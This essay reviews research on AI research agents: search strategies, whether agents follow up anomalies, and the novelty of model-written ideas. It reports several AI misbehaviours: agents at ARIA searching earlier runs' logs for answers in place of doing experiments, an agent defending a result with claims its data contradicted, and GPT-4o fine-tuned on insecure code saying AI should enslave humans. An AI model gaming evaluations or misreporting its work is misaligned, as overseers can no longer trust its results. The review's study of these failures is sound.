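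Even a good score can miss much of what matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. The newer models were still better, and they improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress came from something that pretraining loss doesn't measure, mainly the training that follows pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the same holds for the leading companies' closed models. An agent that could see only pretraining loss would have had no reason to work on that later training.

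### Three advances and the scores behind them

Today's language models depend on three advances that people made before agents could do research: the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For each, one can ask whether the inventors had a score to improve and whether they used parts made for another purpose.

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate between languages. They measured translation quality with a standard score based on overlap with human translations, and they also wanted faster training. The best-known translation networks of the time read sentences word by word, which made the work hard to split across many processors. The transformer relies instead on attention, which lets a network weigh every word against every other at once. Other researchers had invented attention a few years earlier as an addition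 to the word-by-word networks. The transformer's shortcut connections, which make it possible to train many layers, came from image recognition.

The goal was therefore clear in advance, but a strict hill climber could have missed the transformer. Attention alone ignores word order. Removing the word-by-word reading without adding another way to mark each word's position makes translations much worse, so the hill climber would discard the change. Karpathy's agent would have to make both changes in one edit. The translation score was also a poor guide to how important the transformer would become for general-purpose chatbots, images and protein structure.

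In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, so the model can store much more without doing much more computation per word. Robert Jacobs, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed the idea in 1991 to stop the different parts of a task from interfering with each other during training, and tried it on recognising spoken vowels. In 2017 a Google team used it to build very large language models, and they had a clear score, the loss for a given amount of compute.

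Small-scale tests can miss improvements that matter mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers in which a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Some methods hurt performance in small runs and help only in large ones. Karpathy's five-minute test would reject those methods, and might not reliably detect a 10% gain.

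Patel and Han describe a similar problem with data. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from careful filtering, but large models may do better with a larger amount of lower-quality text. An agent that ran only small experiments could therefore learn to filter too aggressively. This is deception in Lehman and Stanley's sense, since raising the small model's score would make the large model worse.

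Companies can reduce this problem by testing promising methods at several scales, though each idea then takes more compute to test. Davidson guesses that companies remeasure their algorithmic progress every few months as their compute grows, and concludes that scale-dependent methods are probably not a major drag on a software-driven acceleration. That conclusion is about the speed of progress, and doesn't help an agent choose which of its unpromising small experiments to repeat at a larger scale.

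The third advance is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the results, and training strengthens the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 made the method famous. The goal already existed, since researchers had used mathematics and programming benchmarks for years. The learning algorithms were based on ones that researchers had tested on simulated robots and video games and later adapted to make chatbots' answers match human preferences.

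This advance is the hardest of the three for an agent that works on one fixed score. It doesn't show up in pretraining loss at all, as Kaplan points out about reinforcement learning in general. Researchers first had to care about a different measure. After that, there were many ordinary improvements that agents could search for.

All three advances fit part of Stanley and Lehman's theory, because each used components that people had made without the final result in mind. But people made many of these components to raise other scores, such as accuracy at recognising images or points in a video game. So the record looks less like a search without objectives than like many groups pursuing different objectives and borrowing from one another, as walkers in POET moved between obstacle courses. An agent whose language model has read the literature can borrow components too, whereas a single loop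 working on a single number would have had to invent them. Because all three cases are famous successes, they can't show how many groups had a good score to improve but made no major advance.

### A hill climber against more elaborate searches

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared search strategies directly by running six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each, for 324 runs in total. All the agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so that differences between them would come from how they searched.

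Each task starts from a published method with working code. In one, the method trains an image classifier on data spread across 20 users, each with a different mix. The agent has 100 experiments of at most 40 minutes each to improve one number. It sees only its results on validation data, and at the end Zou and colleagues' software scores its best program on separate test data.

Each agent's result on a task was its improvement over the starting method, divided by the distance between the best and worst possible scores so that tasks could be compared. Any decline counted as zero. In the classifier task, for example, Karpathy's autoresearch raised accuracy from 45% to about 73%, which gives a result of 0.28.

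Zou and colleagues then split the tasks in half by how easily agents had found improvements in the runs. In "dense" tasks small changes to the code often helped, while in "sparse" ones they rarely did. The table shows the average improvement. They designed a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, after seeing the first results. It searches greedily until it has made almost no progress for 50 experiments, and then explores up to three branches.

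| Agent | How it searches | All 18 tasks | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Hill climbing, then branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | Tree search with notes on earlier experiments | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Hill climbing | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Tree search that also repairs broken programs | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
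| OpenEvolve | MAP-Elites with several populations | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | Separate ideas, all chosen at the start | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | Tree search that balances good branches against little-explored ones | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Over all the tasks, the hill climber practically tied with the best of the original tree searches. Three of the tasks have no worst possible score, so Zou and colleagues had to scale them differently. One of these, on making a language model forget specific information, produced by far the largest numbers. Without it, the two methods still nearly tie, with the hill climber averaging 0.150 and the tree search 0.149.

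The last two columns match what the theory of deception predicts, since greedy search did best where improvements were common and poorly where they were rare. But the evidence is thin. Nearly all of the tree search's lead over autoresearch on the sparse tasks comes from two tasks, recognising digits whose colours are misleading and learning from unlabelled images. On the other seven, the two agents average 0.036 and 0.035. The digit results also varied a lot between the three runs.

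AdaptiveSearch did well in both halves, which suggests that an agent can start greedily and broaden its search only when it gets stuck. But Zou and colleagues designed it to fix a weakness they had found on these same 18 tasks, and once it has branched, it uses a setting for each task that they calculated from the earlier 324 runs. It therefore needs a test on new tasks.

### Does a variety of ideas help?

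Zou and colleagues also measured how varied each agent's attempts were. They used a model to represent the structure of each version of the code as a list of numbers, grouped similar versions, and divided the number of groups by the number of versions that ran. This measure had no relationship with the final result (rank correlation of 0.01), and it had none within the sparse tasks either, where variety should matter most.

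How far an agent moved from the starting program correlated only weakly with success (0.12), and the correlation nearly disappeared within either half of the tasks. OpenEvolve, the agent with the most varied programs, stayed closest to its starting program. Its archive kept many slightly different versions, which is not the kind of diversity that advocates of quality-diversity methods mean.

An earlier study, *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025), reached the opposite conclusion after analysing 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. An agent wins a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human competitors. The team, mostly from Meta, tested six language models in tree-search scaffolds that begin with up to five different ideas.

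They measured diversity by the kinds of machine-learning model that an agent planned to use in those first ideas. If pᵢ is the share of ideas that use kind i, the diversity is the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

An agent that spread its ideas evenly over 8 kinds would have a diversity of 3 bits, and one that spread them over 16 kinds would have 4. Agents with more diverse ideas won more medals (r = 0.57). The correlation is partly a difference between models, because the runs form two clusters, with those using OpenAI's models both more diverse and more successful than those using the other three. A stronger model might both know more methods and write better code.

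Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested whether diversity itself matters in a controlled experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions, using two sets of prompts. Their normal prompts encourage variety, for example by asking for simple ideas first and complicated ones later. The other prompts asked for ideas similar to the agent's earlier ones. The share of attempts that won a medal was lower with these prompts than with the normal ones, by 6.9 percentage points in one scaffold and 8.4 in the other.

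They estimate that about half of this drop came from two competitions, both about rewriting text in a standard form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to try. Much of the benefit of varied ideas therefore came from having alternatives when the agent couldn't get one idea to work. Changing the temperature instead, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, made no difference to the medal rate.

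The two studies conflict less than they appear to. On MLE-bench, an agent has to build a solution from nothing, so its choice among very different kinds of model can decide whether it gets any result at all. On FML-bench, it starts with a working program. Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured variety by counting the kinds of model in an agent's opening ideas, and they told agents to repeat themselves. Zou and colleagues counted groups of similar code across a whole run and never gave that instruction. An agent may need enough variety to escape a bad idea but gain little from more.

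If variety helps mainly by protecting against failed code, it should matter less as models get better at programming. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that benefit to shrink, but they think variety could become more important because, once agents can build anything, their results will depend more on which ideas they try. Neither study tests this.

People chose every task and metric in both studies, so neither tests whether agents would find a worthwhile problem. In FML-bench, people also listed the files the agent could edit. Both sets of tasks come from parts of machine learning that people have already explored. Later papers improved on several of FML-bench's starting methods. Zou and colleagues removed the agents' literature search, but GPT-5.4 may still have remembered those papers from training, which could explain some of its gains. On MLE-bench, most agents won no medals in most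 competitions held after 2022. They may have been applying methods that had long been standard, or the newer competitions may just be harder.

### If improvements become rare

In the invented example above, an agent found five improvements of 1% every night. Suppose instead that the number it finds per night halves every thousand experiments, or ten nights. The agent finds 50 improvements in the first ten nights, 25 in the next ten, then about 12, and the total never reaches 100. Since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, the compute needed never falls below about 37% of what it was at the start. Running the experiments ten times faster would only bring it close to this limit sooner.

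A broader search could raise the limit. In FML-bench, AdaptiveSearch got twice as much improvement as autoresearch from the sparse tasks, but only a fifth of what either got from the dense ones. The gap between sparse and dense tasks partly reflects how Zou and colleagues defined them, since they classed tasks as sparse when agents had found little improvement in them. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a better search strategy alone would restore the earlier pace.

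More compute could also help, by making methods worthwhile that do nothing at small scale. New data could help too, though Patel and Han raise the possibility that progress from data will stall. Nobody is producing another internet, filtering can get only so much out of the existing one, and they didn't test whether model-written text can take its place. They say they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

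Research can also move to a different score, as it did with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Agents could help by proposing new measures and checking whether improving them makes models better overall. This would again be a search guided by a score, with a broad test of ability in place of the loss, and people would still have to decide what that test should contain. It would also be much slower, because testing whether a new measure is useful may take a full round of training. At one round a week, an agent would get about fifty attempts a year, compared with Karpathy's hundred a night, so it would have to be good at guessing which measures are worth trying.

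## How do unexpected results become discoveries, and do AI agents follow them up?

An agent needs some basis for guessing which measures are worth trying. Human researchers often start from an anomaly, a result that contradicts what they expected and they can't yet explain, such as Sheppard's odd batch of diamonds.

### From an odd result to a discovery

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn describes discovery as a process that begins when someone notices an anomaly. They then explore the area around it and change their theory until the odd result is expected. Kuhn thought anomalies were easy to miss, and cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards. A few cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. People who saw these cards only for a moment usually named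 an ordinary card without hesitating.

The sociologist Robert Merton added in the 1940s that a surprise has to be "strategic", meaning that it bears on some general theory, and that seeing this depends on the observer. In a study he used as an example, parents in a new suburb said they went out more than before because so many teenagers were around to mind the children, but the suburb had fewer teenagers than the places they had moved from. Merton took this answer, which could easily have been dismissed as a mistake, as a clue that people in a close community trust their neighbours' teenagers and so feel that there are more of them.

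The whole process has roughly six steps:

1. Hold an expectation. Someone who predicts nothing can't be surprised.
2. See that the result doesn't match it.
3. Rule out a bug, a bad measurement or a fluke. When AlphaGo played Move 37, Go players first thought the operator might have made a mistake, as David Silver of DeepMind recalls in *AI Finds A Way*.
4. Judge that the mismatch matters enough to spend time on.
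5. Change the plan, which usually means putting off the original goal.
6. Build an explanation that predicts something else, and test it.

### Surprises in machine learning

In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They wanted to know whether what it learned would help with other language tasks, so they fitted a simple classifier to its 4,096 internal units to separate positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier used surprisingly few of the units. When they looked into why, they found that one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself and could sort film reviews into positive and negative with about 92% accuracy. They wrote in their announcement that they were very surprised that predicting characters had produced the concept of sentiment. The next year Radford and Sutskever helped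 introduce GPT, which builds on the same idea that a model learns useful things by predicting text.

Researchers discovered adversarial examples while trying to explain how neural networks see. These are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network misreads them. Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers, said in a 2017 Stanford lecture that Christian Szegedy of Google took a picture of, say, a ship and gradually altered it until the network called it an aeroplane. Szegedy expected the picture to start looking like an aeroplane, perhaps with a blue background or wings. Instead, the network changed its answer while the picture looked the same. The researchers' 2013 paper led to a field of research on attacking and defending networks.

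Grokking is when a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI were testing how many sums a small model had to be trained on before it could add new numbers. The models memorised the sums and failed on new ones, which looked like an ordinary negative result. According to *MIT Technology Review*, which interviewed them in 2024, they then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours and found that the models had learned to add. In their paper's best-known example, a network reached near-perfect accuracy on its training examples within a thousand steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on the rest. Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed a network that had learned addition in this way and found that it used trigonometry, and that this mechanism had been forming gradually well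 before the accuracy jumped.

Burda and Edwards could see the mismatch only because nobody had stopped the run, as Karpathy's agent would have done after five minutes.

The most recent case, emergent misalignment, has the best evidence that the result was unexpected. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues were studying whether models can describe habits they learned in training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes and found, by accident, that it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave humans.

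The most obvious explanation was the code itself, so the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a security class. That copy behaved normally, so the effect apparently depended on the intent that the examples implied. Before publishing, they also asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, with the real ones mixed in. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. Without such a survey, anyone can claim afterwards that they would have predicted the results. OpenAI researchers later traced the effect to features inside the model that resemble a "misaligned persona", and reversed it with a little more training.

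Double descent shows that seeing an anomaly isn't enough to make it a discovery. Textbooks said that as a model grows, its error on new data falls and then rises as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing. Marco Loog and colleagues then pointed out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that researchers had published curves like this since 1989. The earlier work attracted little attention outside its own specialty, probably because hardly anyone was then training models large enough for the second fall to matter.

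### The odd results that led nowhere

Like the inventions in Stanley and Lehman's book, these cases are famous because they succeeded. So are penicillin, radioactivity, Teflon and the cosmic microwave background, which *Operationalizing Serendipity* (Yao, Samantray and colleagues, 2025) cites in its opening to argue that automated laboratories should look for surprises. Other surprises turn out to be mistakes. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and the main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Most such errors are caught before they become news.

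The psychologists Kevin Dunbar and Jonathan Fugelsang followed several biology laboratories and found that more than half of the results were unexpected. The scientists first blamed the method for most of these, and usually looked for a new theory only when a result kept recurring. So good researchers normally suspect a mistake when a result surprises them.

Juan Miguel Campanario (1996) reviewed 205 commentaries by scientists on their own highly cited papers and found that 17 of them, or 8%, mentioned serendipity. The true share could be higher, since the scientists had little space and may have tidied up the story, or lower, since they may have played up accidents to make a better story. A 2012 study of about 1,400 drugs in use attributed 6% directly to serendipity and found that another 18% were chemical derivatives of those drugs, which suggests that a lucky discovery can matter mainly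 for what people build on it. No comparable count seems to exist for machine learning.

An agent deciding what to do with an odd result needs to know the share of surprises that become discoveries, which is also different from the share of discoveries that began as surprises. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent runs 100 experiments a night, that five of them look odd, and that one odd result in 200 is a real discovery. If a full investigation takes 20 runs, following up every odd result would take 100 runs a night and yield one discovery every 40 nights on average. If one extra run per odd result is enough to dismiss nine in ten, the total falls to about 15 runs a night (five quick checks, plus on average half a full investigation). Whether following up odd results is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how reliably the agent can tell a bug from a discovery, and how few runs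 it needs to do so.

### Do agents notice false results?

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tests part of that skill with 30 neuroscience papers, each turned into a tree of subtopics, studies and results using GPT-5 Pro and human checking. The agent gets a research topic, proposes a subtopic and then a study, and receives the result from the paper. It then chooses whether to repeat the study, explore another subtopic or draw a conclusion. The environment replaces some true results with plausible false ones that contradict the paper, at a rate the experimenter sets. Immediately asking to repeat the study counts as spotting the false result.

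Cui also showed the models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models got about half right. Some spotted even fewer when the results appeared within the research sequence, and Cui thinks models are less likely to doubt a result when they are trying to keep a long story coherent.

The drop in this comparison may come partly from a higher threshold for objecting, which a different prompt could change. The agents hardly ever asked to repeat a study whose result was true. Suppose an agent repeats 30% of the studies with false results and 2% of those with true ones. It misses most of the false results, but it is fifteen times as likely to ask for a repeat after a false result as after a true one, so it can clearly tell the difference and is only reluctant to act. Asking directly whether a claim is valid also invites suspicion, while a collaborator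 reporting results does not.

The models are also from 2025 (o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). More importantly for open-ended research, InquiTree rewards rejecting false results but doesn't test whether an agent would pursue a real unexpected one. An agent that distrusted everything unexpected would be good at spotting Cui's false results, but it would also have dismissed emergent misalignment.

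### Useful information that agents pass over

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on something useful that they weren't looking for. The researchers put a task's complete solution where the agent would come across it, either in a file called solution.sh or through a command documented as returning the solution. They then counted how often an agent saw the solution and how often it opened or used it.

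| Benchmark | Runs in which agents saw the solution | Runs in which they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench (fixing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | over 90% | at most 6% |

The ranges cover three models. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning after the agents saw the solution. It found no case in which an agent avoided the solution out of suspicion, such as thinking that it was a trap or that using it would be cheating. In the vast majority of cases the reasoning didn't mention the solution, much as Bruner and Postman's subjects didn't mention the red spade. When the researchers put the solution in the prompt instead, agents used it far more often.

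How often agents use a solution they come across depends on the set-up. With more reasoning, one of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, became more likely to use a solution it had seen on Terminal-Bench, up from 18% to 46%. Giving agents only a command line, without a dedicated editing tool, roughly doubled the rate on SWE-bench. The researchers think agents with an editor go straight to their familiar editing routine. Three attempts to train agents to follow up such finds failed, and even with the best combination of settings, agents ignored the solution in most runs.

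I would be careful about extending this to current agents, because the three models were open-weight ones well behind the best of their time. There is also some evidence that newer agents pick up useful things nobody pointed them to. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes tests at ARIA, a British research funding agency, in which agents that could see logs from earlier runs sometimes searched them for answers instead of doing the experiments. The agency had to separate the runs to stop this. But searching for an answer is different from noticing an anomaly, because a file labelled as the solution helps with the agent's existing goal, whereas an anomaly may be useful only for a different one.

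### Evidence that doesn't change the conclusion

An agent that sees a surprising result still has to revise its beliefs in response. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of an agent's reasoning as, for example, stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence that it then did not use, and only 26% showed the agent revising a belief because evidence contradicted it.

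The 26% is a share of all records, including ones where nothing contradicted the agent, so it is not a success rate. A routine simulation that works, for example, may give the agent no reason to revise its beliefs. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine work (82% of records) and less often in tasks built around hypotheses (60%), though that is still a lot. The models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, are old. Switching between two scaffolds made almost no difference, but two is too few to show that no scaffold would help.

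In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built artificial organisms for a controlled test of AI agents. Each organism has 20 invented genes, three outside signals and three visible traits, and a single hidden fault makes the traits abnormal. The agent can turn genes up or down, block them or switch on signals, and see what happens to the traits. It must name the fault, then propose a treatment that makes the traits normal again. Because the researchers know exactly how each organism works, they can calculate what any experiment would have shown under any fault.

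Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both found working treatments for all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus identified only 55% of the faults and Sonnet 35%. Changing a gene further down the chain often makes up for a fault without removing it. Anyone grading the agents only on treatment would have thought they understood the organisms perfectly. Similarly, a hill climber can keep a change that works for reasons nobody understands.

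Gogleva and colleagues then considered possible explanations for the wrong diagnoses. The faults were identifiable in 53 of the 60 organisms they used, so missing information wasn't the main problem. Within each model, sessions with more experiments didn't produce better diagnoses. In cases where other faults also fitted at first but an experiment could rule them out, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, yet named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, the agent suspected the wrong gene and tested it in three ways. Every result favoured the true fault, but the agent ran 14 more experiments and still blamed the gene it had first suspected.

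Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experimental records, cut off just before the diagnosis, and varied the amount of help to find out where the reasoning failed.

| What the models received with the record | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two possible faults and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible faults, without the predictions | 51–74% |
| Neither | 37–77% |

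The models could find the decisive experiment in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it if someone had already worked out what to expect, but their accuracy dropped when they had to work that out themselves. Surprise requires an expectation, so an agent that doesn't form one can see contradictory evidence without recognizing the contradiction.

The agents that succeeded had nearly always turned the faulty gene or signal both up and down. Agents identified 71% of the faults in sessions where they did this, compared with 4% where they changed it in only one direction. The comparison may make the cause easier to see, or agents who already suspected the right cause may have tested it more thoroughly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Prediction is also harder with invented genes than in machine learning, where a model has read thousands of papers about what usually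 happens. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, the best one in the test.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis from theory in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. They argue that a curious agent has to predict how its surroundings will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, and choose the actions from which it expects to learn most. For open-ended research, it must also choose what to predict. They say that current agents explore randomly, not curiously, because a typical agent proposes varied hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its notes. That seems too strong a claim about all agents, and they leave open whether a model could do some of what curiosity requires within its context, without changing its weights. Gogleva and colleagues' first test suggests that models can at least update on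 a result when they are shown the predictions.

One practical remedy would be to make agents write down their predictions before each experiment. A system in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) does something close to this by attaching a probability to every hypothesis and recording what changed it. No hypothesis that started above 70% fell below 50%, and all of these ended up as supported. The agent may have been right about all of them, but ten independent hypotheses that each have a 75% chance of being true would all be true only about 6% of the time. A perfect record on more than a handful would therefore suggest that the agent either starts out underconfident or accepts hypotheses too easily.

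Agents can also be good at one part of following up a result and bad at the next. In *Position* (2026), an agent looking for ways to tell particles apart was given a false belief about electrons, checked it against the data and rejected it. It then chose its own measurement and defended it with three claims that its tables contradicted. Four of the 15 agents in the main comparison defended their choice with physics that didn't fit their data.

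ARIA's tests give the most encouraging evidence that agents can follow up unexpected results. Rowstron and Chadha put agents in five simulated worlds (chemistry, physics, ecology, genetics, and cause and effect) whose rules contradict those on Earth. Each has about five hidden rules. To find them, an agent has to design experiments, notice when results don't fit and give up attractive ideas that are wrong. Scores rose sharply over about six months of model releases. GPT-5.5 found every rule in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in the chemistry world. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any other world.

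These scores take the best of three attempts and don't penalise false rules, so they are better evidence of what the models can do than of how reliably they do it. The agents also knew there were strange rules to find, whereas researchers ordinarily aren't told which odd results matter.

Finally, an agent has to change its plan to follow up an unexpected result. Both agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after disappointing early results, and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, likewise attributes the agents' shortcomings to too little backtracking and a tendency to shrink the task.

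### Building surprise into the system

If agents don't reliably follow up surprises, a scaffold can assign them the job. Yao and colleagues built SciLink to do this for microscopy and related measurements. Image-analysis programs first turn the raw data into numbers. A language model then turns every finding into a claim that could be shown to be false, including findings unrelated to the experiment's purpose. Another agent searches the literature for each claim, and a third rates its novelty from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (groundbreaking). SciLink can then set up a simulation of the finding and suggest the next measurement.

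Yao and colleagues demonstrated SciLink on three samples, and the claims scored 2, 3 and 2. In a sheet of molybdenum disulfide, SciLink identified rows of missing sulfur atoms and correctly classified them as a known effect. The claim that scored 3 was about disordered graphene oxide, and an expert suggested also considering wrinkles in the sheet. For a thin organic film, SciLink recommended scanning a few bright spots more finely. The team says they aimed to show that the system works, not to report discoveries, and that a real test would need a lot of unpublished data. They also warn that the agents sometimes overinterpret the data and that the literature search couldn't process figures.

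SciLink checks whether a claim is in the literature, which is different from checking whether it contradicts an expectation. The exact arrangement of defects in one sample is probably unpublished but unsurprising, while an effect that is well known in one field might solve a puzzle in another.

A Berkeley laboratory that makes and tests battery materials comes closer to looking for real anomalies. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) assigned one agent to find samples that either contained an unexpected crystal structure or conducted ions much better or worse than chemically similar samples. The agent proposed a cause for each anomaly and an experiment to test it. Other agents looked for patterns across all the samples and extended them to new combinations of metals. The anomaly agent mostly returned to regions the laboratory had already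 explored, while the others moved into new ones.

Over 352 samples, the number with both good conductivity and the right structure rose from one among the first 75 that the agents proposed to four among the last 75. This could easily be luck. Even if the improvement is real, the whole system produced it, and nobody ran the laboratory without the anomaly agent to see what difference that agent made.

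Another approach is to reward surprise directly. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) has a language model estimate how likely a hypothesis is, tests the hypothesis on a dataset, and then has the model estimate again. The reward grows with the change in the estimate, so a shift from 80% to 20% earns more than a shift from 80% to 90%. On 21 datasets from fields such as economics and biology, this method found 5–29% more surprising results than other search methods. In a study with people, about two-thirds of the discoveries it counted as surprising also surprised the participants.

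The follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), set out to fix a flaw in that reward. The system judged every new hypothesis against the model's initial beliefs, so it could count the same finding as surprising many times. Human experts found that about 30% of the supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience, and 25% in social science, followed from things the system had already discovered. The new version updates the model's beliefs as it runs. It also favours variety, which matters because a model that chooses its own directions may keep returning to the same ones, as the AI users of Picbreeder did with their favourites. Neither change deals with bugs. A mistake in the data or the analysis can shift a model's beliefs as much as a discovery does, so a search that rewards surprise also rewards errors unless something else checks for them.

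The system in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for surprises in AI research itself. An agent reads a language model's responses to many prompts and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3, another agent follows up by changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. The rating agent uses a written rubric and sees five examples at a time from a set of 185 that the researchers supplied. This screening took more manual effort than any other stage of building the system.

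## Are the research ideas that language models propose new?

An agent that never follows up on an odd result can still come up with something new, because many projects start from an idea. Researchers have tested model-written ideas by asking experts whether individual proposals are new and by measuring how varied thousands of proposals are. The results support different conclusions.

### What experts think of a single idea

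*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first direct comparison between a language-model agent and expert researchers. Forty-nine researchers in language technology each had ten days to write a project proposal on one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or coding. An agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model then put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing who wrote them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84.

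The agent had an advantage because it generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic and submitted only those that a model ranked highest. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The raters also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the halves agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

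Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources. Each received one idea at random and spent about 100 hours on experiments and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. New reviewers rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores.

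| Source of the idea | Novelty, as proposed | Novelty, after the experiments | Overall, as proposed | Overall, after the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (19 ideas) | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Agent (24 ideas) | 5.78 | 4.73 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas lost about a point for novelty, which eliminated their lead, while the researchers' ideas lost almost nothing. The larger drop for the agent's ideas was statistically significant. The researchers' ideas ended up slightly ahead on every measure, but with so few projects, that difference could be due to chance.

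Copying may explain some of the agent's early lead. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 model-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals from a cheaper version of Si's agent, four proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. In 12 of them (24%), the experts found that the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, or combined large parts of two or three without credit, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed it. The share was 36% when Gupta and Pruthi included cases in which they couldn't reach those authors. The plagiarism check built into Si's agent had missed even the closest matches.

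All 50 documents came from models, so the study doesn't show how much borrowing the same search would find in human proposals. It does show how an old idea can seem new to a rater, since someone who doesn't know the original paper has no reason to mark down a good paraphrase.

### A thousand ideas from the same model

Si's first study also found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated for each topic were not near-duplicates of an earlier one, even though the agent saw the titles of its previous ideas and was told not to repeat them. The share of new ideas kept falling as it generated more. The task was narrow, since every idea had to be a new way of prompting a language model, and the study did not ask people for 4,000 such ideas as a comparison.

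This is compatible with the high ratings for novelty, because a rater sees one proposal at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 research groups each ask the same model for an idea, and 60 of them get versions of the same idea. Each group could reasonably find its idea new, but the field would gain at most 41 distinct ideas. An automated laboratory that takes all its ideas from one model would have the same problem on its own. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of model ideas with the ideas in human papers, instead of judging them one by one.

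*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. Tang and Yang collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from microbial ecology to supply chains. They combined five language models with five scaffolds, and each idea began from the titles and abstracts of five related papers. One scaffold only prompted the model for an idea, while the other four could also search for more papers. Those four included the idea stage of The AI Scientist and a version of Google's Co-Scientist, in which hypotheses compete in a tournament. All five scaffolds prompted the model for novel ideas, and one prompted it for ideas unlike anything seen before.

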